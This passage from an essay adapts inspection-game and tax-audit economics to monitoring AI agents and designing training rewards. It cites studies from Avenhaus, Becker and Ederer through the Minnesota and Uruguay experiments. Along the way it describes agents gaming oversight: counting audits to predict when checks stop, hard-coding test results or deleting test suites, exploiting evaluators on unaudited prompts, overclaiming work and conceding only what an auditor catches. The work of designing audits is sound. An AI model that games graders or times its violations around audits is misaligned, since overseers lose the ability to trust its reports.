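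False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance risky. Suppose a check detects half of all violations but wrongly flags one complier in ten, who then receives the full penalty of 4. The average payoff from complying is now −0.4p instead of 0, while the average payoff from violating is 1 − 2.5p. To deter violations, the inspector has to check about 48% of cases instead of 40%.

False alarms also prevent full compliance when the inspector can't commit. In Avenhaus's version of the game, a false alarm leaves both sides worse off. If the inspected party always complied, the inspector would do better not to verify at all, and the party would then start to violate. Avenhaus restores compliance by changing the rules so that the inspector always verifies and announces in advance how strict the test will be. A stricter test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, so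 the best choice is the most lenient test that still makes complying at least as good for the party as violating.

Such a test doesn't always exist. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) give an example with two periods, one inspection and a penalty of 10. Some level of strictness deters a violation that gains 4 or 6, but none deters a violation that gains 12.

When inspections stretch over many stages, the inspector also has to decide when to raise the alarm. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show that if neither side cares about timing, only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation matter, so the inspector can collect evidence until the last stage and decide then. If early detection is worth more, what matters is the average time until an alarm, both when the inspected party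 complies and when it violates. An auditor who reads an AI agent's work log at the end of a week-long task has more evidence than one who checks every hour, but may discover a violation too late to prevent the damage.

### A limited stock of inspections

Some inspectors have a fixed number of checks, so they can't check a fixed share of cases. Dresher (1962) analysed this case for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. His examples include a nuclear test ban under which an inspector may investigate only a limited number of seismic events. In the version of the game that later authors have studied most, the inspected party can count the inspections and knows when none are left.

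A two-period game allows one inspection and at most one violation, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4 as before. If the inspected party can't see the inspections, the inspector can pick a period by coin flip. A violation in either period then has an expected payoff of −1.5, so the party complies.

If the party can see the inspections, it can wait. After an inspection in the first period, a violation in the second is safe. Let p be the probability of an inspection in the first period:

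violating now: 1 − 5p

waiting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The second line contains a zero because an inspector who still has the inspection will use it in the last period. The two options are equal when p is 1/6, so the inspector saves the inspection for the last period five times out of six, and the inspected party still gains 1/6 on average. Avenhaus and Krieger give a general formula for this gain, which is 1 / (2 + penalty) when the reward is 1. A harsher penalty shrinks the gain but never brings it to zero, so no penalty completely deters a party that can watch the inspector.

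Longer games can be solved by working backwards from shorter ones. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and the party waits in the first period. If the inspector inspects then, the party can violate later and gain 1. If not, the party enters the two-period game, which is worth 1/6. If the probability of inspection in the first period is p, waiting is worth p + (1 − p)/6 and violating is worth 1 − 5p. These are equal when p is 1/7, and the party gains 2/7 on average. The solution for three periods then gives the solution for four, and so on.

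Von Stengel solved this recursion for any number of periods and inspections. Let n be the number of periods left, m the number of inspections left, b the penalty and C(n, i) the number of ways to choose i things out of n. He defines

S(n, m) = sum over i from 0 to m of C(n, i) × b^(m − i)

and shows that

probability of inspecting now = S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m)

For a single violation with a reward of 1, the party's average gain is C(n − 1, m) / S(n, m). With ten periods, two inspections and a penalty of 4, S(10, 2) is 16 + 40 + 45 = 101 and S(9, 1) is 4 + 9 = 13. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 13/101, or about 13%, and the party gains 36/101, or about 0.36, on average. If the party could not see the inspections, the inspector could pick two of the ten periods at random. Each period would then have a 20% chance of being inspected, and the party's average gain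 would be zero.

Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last may be the most valuable because it completes a bomb. In his solution, the probability of inspecting doesn't depend on how many violations the party still plans or what they are worth. The inspector usually can't know whether earlier violations went unnoticed, but can follow the same rule either way. This works only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

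Commitment helps here too, though it can't produce full compliance. If the inspector commits to letting a roulette wheel decide, with the same probabilities, the party complies as long as any inspections are left and violates once they run out. In the two-period game, suppose the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation, 0.4 from a caught one and nothing from inspecting, apart from having one fewer inspection left. Commitment then cuts the inspector's average loss from 0.625 to about 0.167.

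An inspector can avoid the problem by not having a fixed number of inspections. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections, with a public random device choosing which cases to inspect. If each case has its own 20% draw, the other side learns nothing about the next inspection by counting past ones. The drawback is an unpredictable budget. Out of ten cases, an inspector would check two on average, but none about 11% of the time. A team that gives its human auditors a fixed number of audits per week has a predictable budget, but an agent that can find out how many audits they have already done can better predict whether more are coming.

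### Low probability, high fines

If the inspector can commit, the required inspection rate in the basic game is 1 / (1 + penalty). Raising the penalty from 4 to 99 lowers that rate from 20% of cases to 1%, and lowers the inspector's cost of securing compliance from 0.04 to 0.002. The economist Gary Becker started this line of argument in 1968 with a model in which a criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of detection. Police work is expensive and fines cost society little, so rare checks and enormous fines seem to be the best policy under Becker's model.

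One limit on fines is how much the inspected party can pay. If it owns only 10, a fine of 99 deters no more than a fine of 10, and the inspector has to check at least 9% of cases.

A larger penalty also concentrates the harm from false alarms on fewer people. Suppose, as before, that a check catches half of violations and wrongly accuses one complier in ten. With a penalty of 4, the inspector must check about 48% of cases, and about one complier in 21 is penalized by mistake. With a penalty of 99, the inspector needs to check only 2.5% of cases, and about one complier in 400 is penalized by mistake. The average loss to a complier rises slightly, from 0.19 to 0.25, but each complier who is penalized loses 99 instead of 4.

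Enormous fines also remove the difference in penalty between small and large violations. If a coding agent faces the maximum penalty for hard-coding one test result, it has nothing more to lose by deleting the whole test suite. To keep the difference, an inspector has to penalize small violations less and then check for them more often.

And all of this depends on commitment. Without it, the higher fine mainly makes the inspector lazier, which is Tsebelis's objection to Becker.

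### Why the best audits are random

Inspection games take the payoffs as given. Economists have also asked what rules an auditor would choose if it could design the payments, penalties and audits together. Robert Townsend introduced the standard model, *costly state verification*, in 1979. One side knows something, such as its own income, and the other can find it out only by paying for an audit. Townsend concentrated on rules under which a given report either always or never leads to an audit. Border and Sobel in 1987 and Mookherjee and Png in 1989 allowed audits to be random.

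A small example shows why random audits are cheaper. Taxpayers earn either 100 or 20. High earners owe 30 in tax and low earners owe nothing. If an audit finds that a high earner reported 20, the tax office can take everything they have. It has no reason to audit anyone who reports 100, since nobody gains by overstating their income. If it never audits reports of 20, every high earner will report 20. If it audits all of them, nobody will lie, but it will pay for far more audits than it needs.

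A high earner who reports honestly keeps 70. One who lies keeps 100 if not audited and nothing if audited. If each low report is audited with probability p, lying yields an average of (1 − p) × 100. Honesty is at least as good when that average is no more than 70, so auditing 30% of low reports is enough. The always-or-never rule costs more than three times as much for the same result.

The office can do still better by rewarding people whom an audit finds honest. Suppose it charges everyone who reports 20 a fee of 6 and pays about 23.5 to those who pass an audit. A high earner who lies now keeps only 94 without an audit and never collects the reward, so an audit rate of about 25.5% is enough to deter lying. Honest low earners get the fee back on average, but they face a gamble. If they dislike risk, the office has to weigh that against the savings. Mookherjee and Png show that random audits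 with rewards for honest reports are optimal under very general conditions.

In *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, Fagart and Picard (1999) work out the best insurance contract when the insurer checks only some claims. For customers with a standard kind of risk aversion, the insurer pays somewhat less on unchecked claims than on checked ones, but the difference disappears as losses become very large. Like the tax office's fee, the lower payment on unchecked claims makes a false claim less attractive.

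When an auditor can check only a fixed number of people, randomness alone isn't enough. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study someone who divides a resource among several people, each of whom wants as much as possible. The best rule combines random audits targeted at certain claims with changes to how much people receive, so that people gain less by lying.

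A high score is to an evaluator what a low tax report is to a tax inspector, because a policy or agent gains by making bad work look good. Audits of responses that already score badly are therefore mostly wasted, and a developer would do better to audit a random share of the high-scoring ones. That share has to be large enough that a bad response with a high score gets less reward on average than an honest one.

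These models usually assume that the inspector can commit to an audit policy. In *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), a model of tax audits, the audit probability is part of the contract, so the tax office has to carry it out. Pollrich (2017) explains in *Mediated audits* why this is a strong assumption. Once the rules make everyone report honestly, an audit costs money and reveals nothing, so the office would rather skip it. A random policy also makes it hard to tell whether the office is skipping audits it committed to. At an audit rate of 30%, three low reports would all go unaudited by chance about a third of the time.

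Audit totals are easier to check. At an audit rate of 30%, 1,000 low reports should lead to about 300 audits, and a total of 200 would be almost impossible by chance. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) proposes handing the audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. In the paper's model, this works as well as full commitment. A government that keeps the decision and only promises to meet the same totals does worse.

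## Hiding how performance will be weighted

An evaluator can hide what a check will cover as well as which cases will be checked. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, because candidates who can't tell which part of the subject will come up have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to him and give recent cases where disclosing the criteria led to gaming. In one case, the magazine U.S. News published the weights behind its ranking of American law schools. Some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median admission scores, and by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

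Hidden weights can prevent this kind of gaming, but only with people who dislike risk, and those people have to bear more of it.

### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. An hour produces 1.2 units of output on task A and 1 unit on task B. After the work is finished, the employer flips a coin to choose one task and pays only for that task's output.

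| Hours on A | Pay if the coin picks A | Pay if the coin picks B | Average pay | Certain pay that a worker with logarithmic utility would value equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 2 | 5.8 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8 | 5.2 | 4.38 |

A worker who maximizes average pay spends all ten hours on A, because each hour moved from B to A raises average pay by 0.1. The worker would do the same if the employer dropped the lottery and paid for both tasks at half the rate.

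Economists describe a *risk-averse* worker with a utility function that flattens as pay rises, so that an extra unit of pay matters more when pay is low. If utility is the logarithm of pay and h is the number of hours on A, the worker maximizes

½ × log(1.2 × h) + ½ × log(10 − h)

The 1.2 only adds a constant, so the best choice is h = 5. But if the employer paid half the rate for both tasks, this worker would also spend all ten hours on A. The lottery therefore changes behaviour only because the worker's utility is curved, and the effect is smaller when the curvature is slight. A worker whose utility is pay to the power 0.9 would still spend about 8.4 hours on A.

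### What the employer doesn't know

In the example, the employer could simply pay more for task B. Ederer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only the worker, whom they call the agent, knows which task is easier. Each task is equally likely to be the cheaper one for the agent, and

cost of effort = ½ × (effort on the cheaper task + λ × effort on the costlier task)²

where λ is at least 1. Measured performance on each task is effort plus a random error. The employer wants balanced work, and its benefit before wages is

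(δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

where a larger δ means that balance matters more. The agent is risk-averse to a degree r. Finally, the pay formula must be linear once the weights are known, with a fixed sum plus a rate for each task.

If λ is above 1 and the employer announces equal rates, the agent works only on the task they find easier. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't solve the problem. A contract that pays extra for task B is meant for agents who find B harder, but it is even more attractive to those who find B easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

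In their opaque contract, a coin flip decides which task earns the full rate β, and the other earns only k × β. The agent chooses its efforts before the flip. If it works on both tasks, then

effort on cheaper task − effort on costlier task = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [r × β × (1 − k)]

Suppose λ is 1.2, β is 1 and k is 0. An agent with r = 1 puts 0.31 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. With r = 4, the efforts are 0.23 and 0.19. If r is below about 0.4, the agent ignores the harder task, as it would under announced equal rates.

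The lottery also works only if the rates differ enough. If k is 0.9, the less costly task pays more per unit of cost whichever way the coin lands, so even an extremely risk-averse agent has no reason to hedge. The same thing happens when the employer picks several tasks at random from a longer list. If the employer pays for a random nine of ten tasks, and the agent finds one task 1.2 times as costly as the others, it never works on that task.

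### When the risk is worth it

Hidden weights expose the agent to two kinds of risk. Its pay depends on the coin unless it puts equal effort into both tasks, and measurement error affects its pay more because the errors on the two tasks no longer average out as well. With k at 0 and independent errors, measurement error causes at least twice as much variance in pay as it would under equal announced rates that induce the same cost of effort. The employer has to pay more to compensate for both risks, or the agent will turn down the job.

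An announced contract is better for the employer if any of these conditions holds:

- The employer knows which task the agent finds cheaper.
- Both tasks are equally costly to the agent, and the measurement errors are not perfectly correlated.
- The agent isn't risk-averse enough for the lottery to make it work on both tasks.
- The employer's preference for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference between the tasks (δ is no larger than λ).

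Ederer and colleagues also prove that the best lottery beats every menu of announced linear contracts in three limiting cases, provided that balance matters enough to the employer. In the first, the agent prefers one task only very slightly. In the second, the agent is extremely risk-averse and the measurement errors are tiny. In the third, the errors are either tiny or almost perfectly correlated, so using both measures hardly reduces the risk. In all three, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent preferred. Their numerical results show that the lottery can also beat the menus far from these limits.

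Under announced rates, a small change in costs can sharply change how the agent divides its effort. If the two tasks' costs are exactly equal, the agent doesn't care how it divides its effort, and the model assumes that it does what the employer prefers. If one task becomes even 1% cheaper, the agent abandons the other. Under the lottery, the same change shifts its effort only slightly.

Unlike the inspector in the last section, the employer doesn't need to commit to its lottery. It doesn't know which type of agent it has hired, so it expects the same output from both tasks and has no reason to favour either. Ederer and colleagues found that even an employer who waits to see the results and then picks the cheaper formula gets more balanced work than with the coin flip, because an agent that neglects a task makes the employer more likely to give that task the higher weight.

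The restriction to linear pay is crucial, though. Without it, some announced formula would give the agent the same incentives as the lottery at a lower average wage. In the ten-hour example, the employer could measure both outputs and pay

√(output on A × output on B)

The worker with logarithmic utility values this certain payment as much as the lottery, however the hours are divided, and so still spends five hours on each task. The employer pays 5.48 instead of an average of 5.5. The formula also makes a worker who cares only about average pay split the hours equally, which the lottery can't do.

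Ederer and colleagues exclude such formulas because they are complicated to describe and hard for people to understand, but this objection is weaker when the reward is a line of training code. The lottery still has an advantage when the employer can afford to measure only one task.

### Adding curvature to a policy's reward

Standard policy-gradient training, including GRPO, pushes a policy towards higher average reward. The policy is therefore like the worker who spends all ten hours on A. Random weights don't make it hedge, for the reason given in the discussion of drawing one judge.

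A developer can supply the missing curvature with a *concave* transformation of the reward, one that flattens as the score rises, such as a square root. Suppose a coin flip picks one of two criteria. A one-sided response scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, while a balanced response scores 0.4 on both. The one-sided response wins with an average of 0.5. If the developer takes the square root of each score after the draw, the one-sided response still averages 0.5, but the balanced response now gets 0.63 and wins.

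If the developer averages the two criteria before taking the square root, the one-sided response gets 0.71 and wins again. The transformation also doesn't help with pass-or-fail scores, because it can only replace 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect too. If all the responses in a group share one draw and have only two different scores, the division preserves only the order of those scores, which the square root doesn't change. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would preserve the effect.

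Even with a concave transformation, a developer who can score both criteria doesn't need the lottery. Taking the square root of each score and averaging the results gives the same average reward without the noise of the draw.

The transformation also penalizes variation that has nothing to do with balance. Suppose a noisy judge scores a good answer 1.0 or 0.2 with equal probability, for an average of 0.6, and always scores a blander answer 0.55. After the square root, the good answer averages 0.72 and the bland one 0.74. The policy would learn to avoid answers that the judge scores inconsistently, even when their average score is higher.

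Rubric Dropout has no such transformation, so its gains can't come from a policy hedging against risk. An agent that reasons about its grader might still hedge if it considers a very low score much worse than a middling one. A developer would have to test for this preference, because an agent can reason about its grader without disliking risk.

### When to announce what the test covers

Even people who don't mind risk can respond differently to announced and hidden tests when the examiner can check only a few things. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) argues that the best policy depends on how hard it is to learn and how expensive it is to monitor.

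Suppose a test covers 10 of 100 topics, and knowing a tested topic gives a student 10 points of benefit. If the topics are secret, studying any one of them is worth 1 point on average. A student for whom the effort of learning a topic is equivalent to losing 0.5 points will study all 100, while a student for whom it is equivalent to losing 3 points will study none. If the school announces the 10 topics, both will study only those 10, so the first student studies less than before and the second studies more.

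Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning hard, and setting a vaguer standard for more able students. The same reasoning applies to speeding. If police can patrol only 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine is 10, hidden patrols deter a driver who gains 0.5 per mile from speeding, but not one who gains 3. If police announce which miles they patrol, the driver who gains 3 slows down on those 10 miles, but the driver who gains 0.5 can now speed on the other 90.

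### Announced crackdowns

Police sometimes announce that they will watch one group or place much more closely than others where crime is just as likely. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows why this can reduce crime even when nobody misjudges the risk of being caught.

In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. Police can check 50 people. If they choose people at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of a check, and all 50 potential criminals offend. Now suppose that 50 of the citizens have brown eyes, which has nothing to do with criminality, and the police announce they will check exactly those 50. The 25 potential criminals with brown eyes obey the law, so the crime rate falls from 50% to 25%.

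In the general model, a person commits a crime if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of a check. Checking everyone at the same rate is best if each increase in that chance deters fewer people than the last. A crackdown, which checks one group more heavily than another, can help if deterrence rises faster as checks become more likely, for example because almost nobody is deterred until the chance is high. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that two levels of monitoring are then enough. Lazear's test leaves the remaining topics untested, but in this model it can be better to check the second group lightly than not at all.

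People must know which group they are in, since they can't respond to a crackdown they haven't heard about. They also must not be able to switch groups easily.

The same logic could apply to a policy that responds only to average reward. In the first section's audit example, an exploit stopped earning more reward than honest work once audits reached a quarter of cases. A developer who can audit only 10% of responses won't deter the exploit by spreading audits evenly. Auditing 30% of responses to a recognizable third of the prompts would make honest work earn more there. But the policy could then exploit the evaluator on the other two thirds, so this makes sense only if the developer can't audit enough responses to deter the exploit on all prompts.

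Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. Police announced a stretch of highway and a six-hour period, but hid the radar machine and didn't reveal its direction or exact hours. On the two main highways, a driver's estimated chance of being monitored was 20% to 24% during an announced period and 1% to 2% otherwise. Depending on the statistical model, announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5% to 15.5% on one highway and by 8% to 18.7% on the other.

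In 2002, when the police could issue more than twice as many tickets as in 2000, they made about five times as many announcements but monitored each announced period about as intensely, as the theory predicts. The data can't show whether monitoring evenly would have worked worse, because they cover drivers' behavior at only two levels of monitoring.

Some criminologists recommend nearly the opposite approach, in which police keep drivers as unsure as possible about where and when crackdowns will happen, so that drivers overestimate the risk when nobody is watching. In the Belgian data, drivers didn't slow down on roads other than the announced ones, which they should have done if the announcements simply reminded them of the police.

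## What tax audits show when the audit risk is known

The Belgian drivers knew roughly when the police were watching. Some tax offices have gone further and told individual taxpayers their chance of an audit, then looked at what each paid. These experiments show whether people respond to a known risk as inspection games assume.

### When evasion pays

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972, in the tradition of Becker's theory of crime. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, restates it. A taxpayer has income W and hides an amount e of it. The tax rate is t and the chance of detection is p. A detected evader pays a penalty rate θ on the hidden income instead of t, so

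income if undetected = (1 − t) × W + t × e

income if detected = (1 − t) × W − (θ − t) × e

The taxpayer chooses e to maximize

expected utility = (1 − p) × U(income if undetected) + p × U(income if detected)

where U is the utility function of someone who dislikes risk. Hiding at least some income pays whenever

t > p × θ

Risk aversion affects only how much the taxpayer hides. It doesn't appear in this condition because hiding a very small amount involves almost no risk.

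Suppose a taxpayer earns 100, the tax rate is 30%, and hidden income is charged at 60% instead if it is detected. Hiding income then raises the taxpayer's average income if the chance of detection is below 50%. A taxpayer with logarithmic utility hides 47 when the chance is 40%, 93 when it is 30%, and everything when it is below about 29%. A taxpayer who cares only about average income, like a policy that responds only to average reward, hides everything whenever the chance is below 50%.

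In the model, a higher penalty or a higher chance of detection reduces evasion. A higher tax rate can increase or reduce evasion, because it makes hiding income more profitable but also leaves the taxpayer poorer and therefore more cautious.

### Why most people pay anyway

By this reasoning, almost everyone should cheat. *Why do people pay taxes?* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2007) gives realistic audit probabilities of 1% to 3%, and penalties of 0.5 to 2 times the evaded tax on top of the tax itself. Even at the highest of these figures, evading a pound of tax gains 91 pence on average. Yet the US Internal Revenue Service estimates that individuals underreported only 16.7% of the income tax they owed in 2014 to 2016 (*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025).

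Much of the explanation is that tax offices can catch people without an audit. In most Western countries, employers report wages directly to the tax office, and banks often report interest, so an employee who leaves out part of a salary is almost certain to be caught, however rare audits are.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

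The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

This result should carry over to AI systems because it depends on the chance of detection rather than on how people feel about it. If a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, a script can check every such report against the test log. Random audits are then needed only for claims that leave no independent record.

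Sandmo also considers conscience and stigma. If people feel guilty about cheating, they evade tax only when the gain exceeds the expected penalty by enough to make up for the guilt. That could explain why some people pass up a profitable chance to cheat, but a model trained on scores has no such deterrent unless its training creates one.

### A letter promising an examination

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. The tax year had already ended, so the letter could change what people reported but not what they had earned. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod found that low- and middle-income taxpayers who got the letter increased their tax payments compared with a control group. The effect was much stronger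 among those with more opportunity to evade.

The department's own report, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), found that low- and middle-income taxpayers reported $1,131 more income than the control group and paid $87 (about 6%) more state tax. Those who had business or farm income and paid estimated tax in instalments paid $186 more, and the rest paid $36 more. The sample deliberately overrepresented people likely to evade. After reweighting to match the state's population, the average increase in tax was only $41, with a standard error of $24.

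Taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 responded differently. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) report in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* that the income they declared "fell sharply relative to the control group". Coleman describes a more mixed reaction. Declared income fell by $1,945 on average relative to the control group, but the standard error was almost $30,000 because a few very large changes dominate the average. A rank-based test, which such extremes affect much less, did find a modest fall. But 21% of the high earners who got the letter declared extra items of income that Minnesota taxes separately, compared with 13% of the control group.

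Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that wealthy taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. If the law leaves room for argument and the auditor is unlikely to find everything, a taxpayer who expects to bargain has a reason to start by reporting a low figure. This explanation doesn't require taxpayers to be afraid or to misjudge probabilities, so it could also apply to an AI agent that can argue with its auditor. Such an agent might claim more than it did and concede only the points that the auditor raises.

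### Letters that state the odds

The Minnesota letter promised every recipient an examination, so it couldn't show whether people respond more to a higher audit probability. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues tested this with Uruguay's tax authority in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017). Their letters reached 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that paid value-added tax (VAT). The authority could check a firm's paper invoices only in an audit, so the firms had good reason to care about the audit rate.

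All the firms got a letter, so the experiment compared different messages. About 2,000 firms got a baseline letter with general information. Another 10,000 or so got the same letter with the probability of at least one audit in the next three years and the typical penalty for evasion added. To vary these figures without lying, the researchers calculated them for each firm from a random sample of 50 similar firms. Because the samples differed, some firms read that the audit probability was 2% and others that it was 25%. The stated penalties ranged from 15% to 68% of the evaded tax.

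Adding the figures raised VAT payments by 7.0% over the following year. The effect was half as large in the second year and no longer statistically significant. But neither the size of the stated probability nor the stated penalty made a detectable difference. For each additional percentage point of stated probability, payments changed by −0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54% to 0.41%.

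Bérgolo and colleagues fitted the standard model to Uruguay's estimated VAT evasion rate of 26%. The basic version predicts that firms evade all their VAT, so the researchers added a 58% chance of detection by means other than an audit. The adjusted model predicted that each extra percentage point of audit probability would raise payments by about 4.5%, and other ways of fitting it gave similar predictions. The data clearly rule out an effect that large, but not a milder one. At the upper end of the confidence interval, firms that read an audit probability of 25% would have paid about 9% more than firms that read 2%.

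In a separate test, the tax authority took about 4,000 firms that it considered high-risk and told a random half that they had a 25% chance of being audited the next year and the other half that their chance was 50%. It committed to auditing at those rates. The second group paid about 5% more, with a confidence interval from −2% to 12%. Bérgolo and colleagues treat this as further evidence that firms ignore the probability. But 5% is not much smaller than the effect of the main letter, so this test can't distinguish between no response and a moderate one.

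The firms' beliefs are harder to reconcile with the standard model. Nine months after the letters, the researchers surveyed some of the owners. Those who had received no information about audits estimated the three-year audit probability at 40.7% on average, when it was actually 11.7%. Those who had received the audit figures estimated it at 35.2%. The letter therefore seems to have made audits look less likely, yet firms still paid more. But the survey covered only about 500 firms, and paying more could itself have led owners to expect fewer audits, since the authority audits suspected evaders more often.

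### Is it fear?

Bérgolo and colleagues think the letters frightened people. According to the *risk-as-feelings* theory, frightening events provoke a quick emotional response that depends little on how likely they are. Psychologists call this insensitivity *probability neglect*. The letters would then deter tax evasion even if the tax office never caught anyone.

There are other possible explanations:

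- The letter may have reminded firms of a risk they usually ignored. That would explain why payments rose even though firms' estimates of the risk fell. But a reminder of a 25% risk should have more effect than a reminder of a 2% risk, and Bérgolo and colleagues argue that a reminder would wear off in less than a year.
- The person who read the letter may not have been the one who decided how much tax to pay. This is unlikely to matter much, since three quarters of the firms had five employees or fewer, and the effect was similar in the larger ones.
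- People may treat very small probabilities as if they were zero, as some versions of prospect theory allow. But 25% and 50% aren't very small.
- Firms may have suspected that the authority was watching them in particular. The letter stated that it had selected them at random, and even a suspicious owner should worry more about a higher number.

Fear fits the results better than any of these, but the experiment didn't measure it. The evidence for it comes from other sources, such as an IRS survey in which 61% of American taxpayers said fear of an audit influenced their honesty. Some of the effect may also have come from receiving any pointed message from the tax office. A letter that described the schools and police cars unpaid taxes could fund, and didn't mention audits, raised payments by 5.1% in the first year, but the effect was gone by the second.

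Other experiments also found little response to the stated probability. In a German study of a church tax, letters stating audit probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% had statistically indistinguishable effects. In Denmark, raising the stated probability from 50% to 100% increased reported income by only 0.025%. But the Danish result is weak evidence of probability neglect, because third parties had already reported most of the income and the standard model also predicts a very small change.

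Probability neglect is a finding about human psychology, and it is weak evidence about how a model trained on scores would behave. Such a model responds only to the audits it undergoes, so a frightening message about audits would not change its rewards if no audits followed.

An agent that reasons about its grader could respond to the message, but there is no reason to assume it would overreact as the Uruguayan firms seem to have done. The late o3 checkpoint described in the first section also gave the stated probability too little weight, but it cheated more as a result.

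### What the letters achieve on average

Tax offices have tested many such letters. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined the results of randomized trials that measured whether people filed, reported or paid their taxes. Without a message, about 25% of taxpayers complied. A simple reminder raised this by 2.7 percentage points. Appeals to morality or social norms added 1.4 points to the effect of a reminder, while warnings about audits or penalties added 3.2. A reminder with a warning therefore raised compliance from about 25% to 31%.

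More than half of the estimates come from people who were already late in paying, which is why the starting figure is so low. Getting someone to pay a bill the tax office already knows about is different from getting them to reveal hidden income. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers report positive and statistically significant results selectively, so the true averages may be lower. They also found that the letters work best in the very short run.

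A recent trial with 12,000 small Indonesian businesses produced the same ranking. Dong, Satyadini and Sinning (2025), in *Location Matters*, compared letters about enforcement, how to comply and public services. All three types of letter improved compliance, and the enforcement letters improved it the most.

Laboratory games let researchers change the real audit rate, not just what people are told about it. *40 years of tax evasion games* (Alm and Malézieux, 2025) pooled individual data from 70 papers and found that audits and fines affect whether people evade differently from how much they evade, so a single estimate of "the effect of audits" can combine two different responses. In a 1992 experiment, students evaded less when audits were more likely, but they responded much less than the standard model predicts.

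### After an audit

Taxpayers who already know the audit rate and the penalty learn nothing new about either from an audit, so it shouldn't change what they report the next year. In some laboratory games, however, people report less income just after an audit. Researchers call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after the idea that soldiers shelter in fresh craters because they believe a second shell won't land in the same place. One explanation is that people think another audit is less likely right after the first, which is false when the experimenter draws each audit independently. Another is that they cheat to win back what the audit took from them.

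If an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use, the inspected party is right to expect a pause after each one and relax. In Uruguay, by contrast, owners of recently audited firms put the probability of an audit in the next three years at 63.9%, compared with 38.1% among owners of other firms. The recently audited owners may have been partly right to expect more audits, because the tax authority targets firms it suspects.

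Real audits mostly increase later payments, though the type of audit matters. Beer and colleagues studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. More than 3,000 of them had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 return, and almost 14,000 had one by mail. The IRS hadn't chosen whom to audit at random, so the researchers reweighted the unaudited group to resemble the audited groups on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's risk scores. They then compared how each group's reported tax changed.

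| Type of audit | Started before the next return | Started after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Reported tax rose 42% over two years | Reported tax rose 21% |
| By mail | Reported tax fell 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Reported tax rose 26% in the first year it could respond |

A mail audit costs the IRS $564 on average and a face-to-face audit $6,418, so late mail audits still look attractive. Beer and colleagues can't explain why early mail audits backfire. Many people don't seem to take mail audits seriously, since most survey respondents who had been through one said they had never been audited. But this doesn't explain why only the early ones backfire, because it should weaken the late ones too. Differences in the tax issues under review don't explain it either, so Beer and colleagues suspect a psychological cause.

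A policy in training has no reason to show a bomb-crater effect, because its updates don't depend on a belief that another audit is unlikely soon after the last one. An agent that remembers its past audits could still reason this way, especially if it learned the habit from human writing.

Audits that miss evasion are a more direct concern. Beer and colleagues cite earlier research in which taxpayers became less compliant after an audit failed to detect their evasion, presumably because they had learned what the auditor couldn't see. Training can produce the same result without this reasoning, because it reinforces a hack that passes an audit.

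## Whether unpredictability itself deters: evidence from the field

Taxpayers can learn which returns an office checks and what its auditors miss. Most of the tax experiments varied how many audits people faced or expected, so they are weak evidence about secrecy. To find out whether unpredictability itself deters, researchers have to keep the number of checks the same and change only what people can know about them.

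Suppose a tax office can audit 5 of 100 returns. It could announce that it will draw the five at random, so everyone faces a known 5% chance. It could keep the number secret, so people are unsure of the rate. Or it could announce the number but pick the returns with a secret formula, so nobody knows whether their own chance is close to zero or close to 100%. The predictable alternative is a public rule, such as auditing the five largest returns.

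### A public threshold

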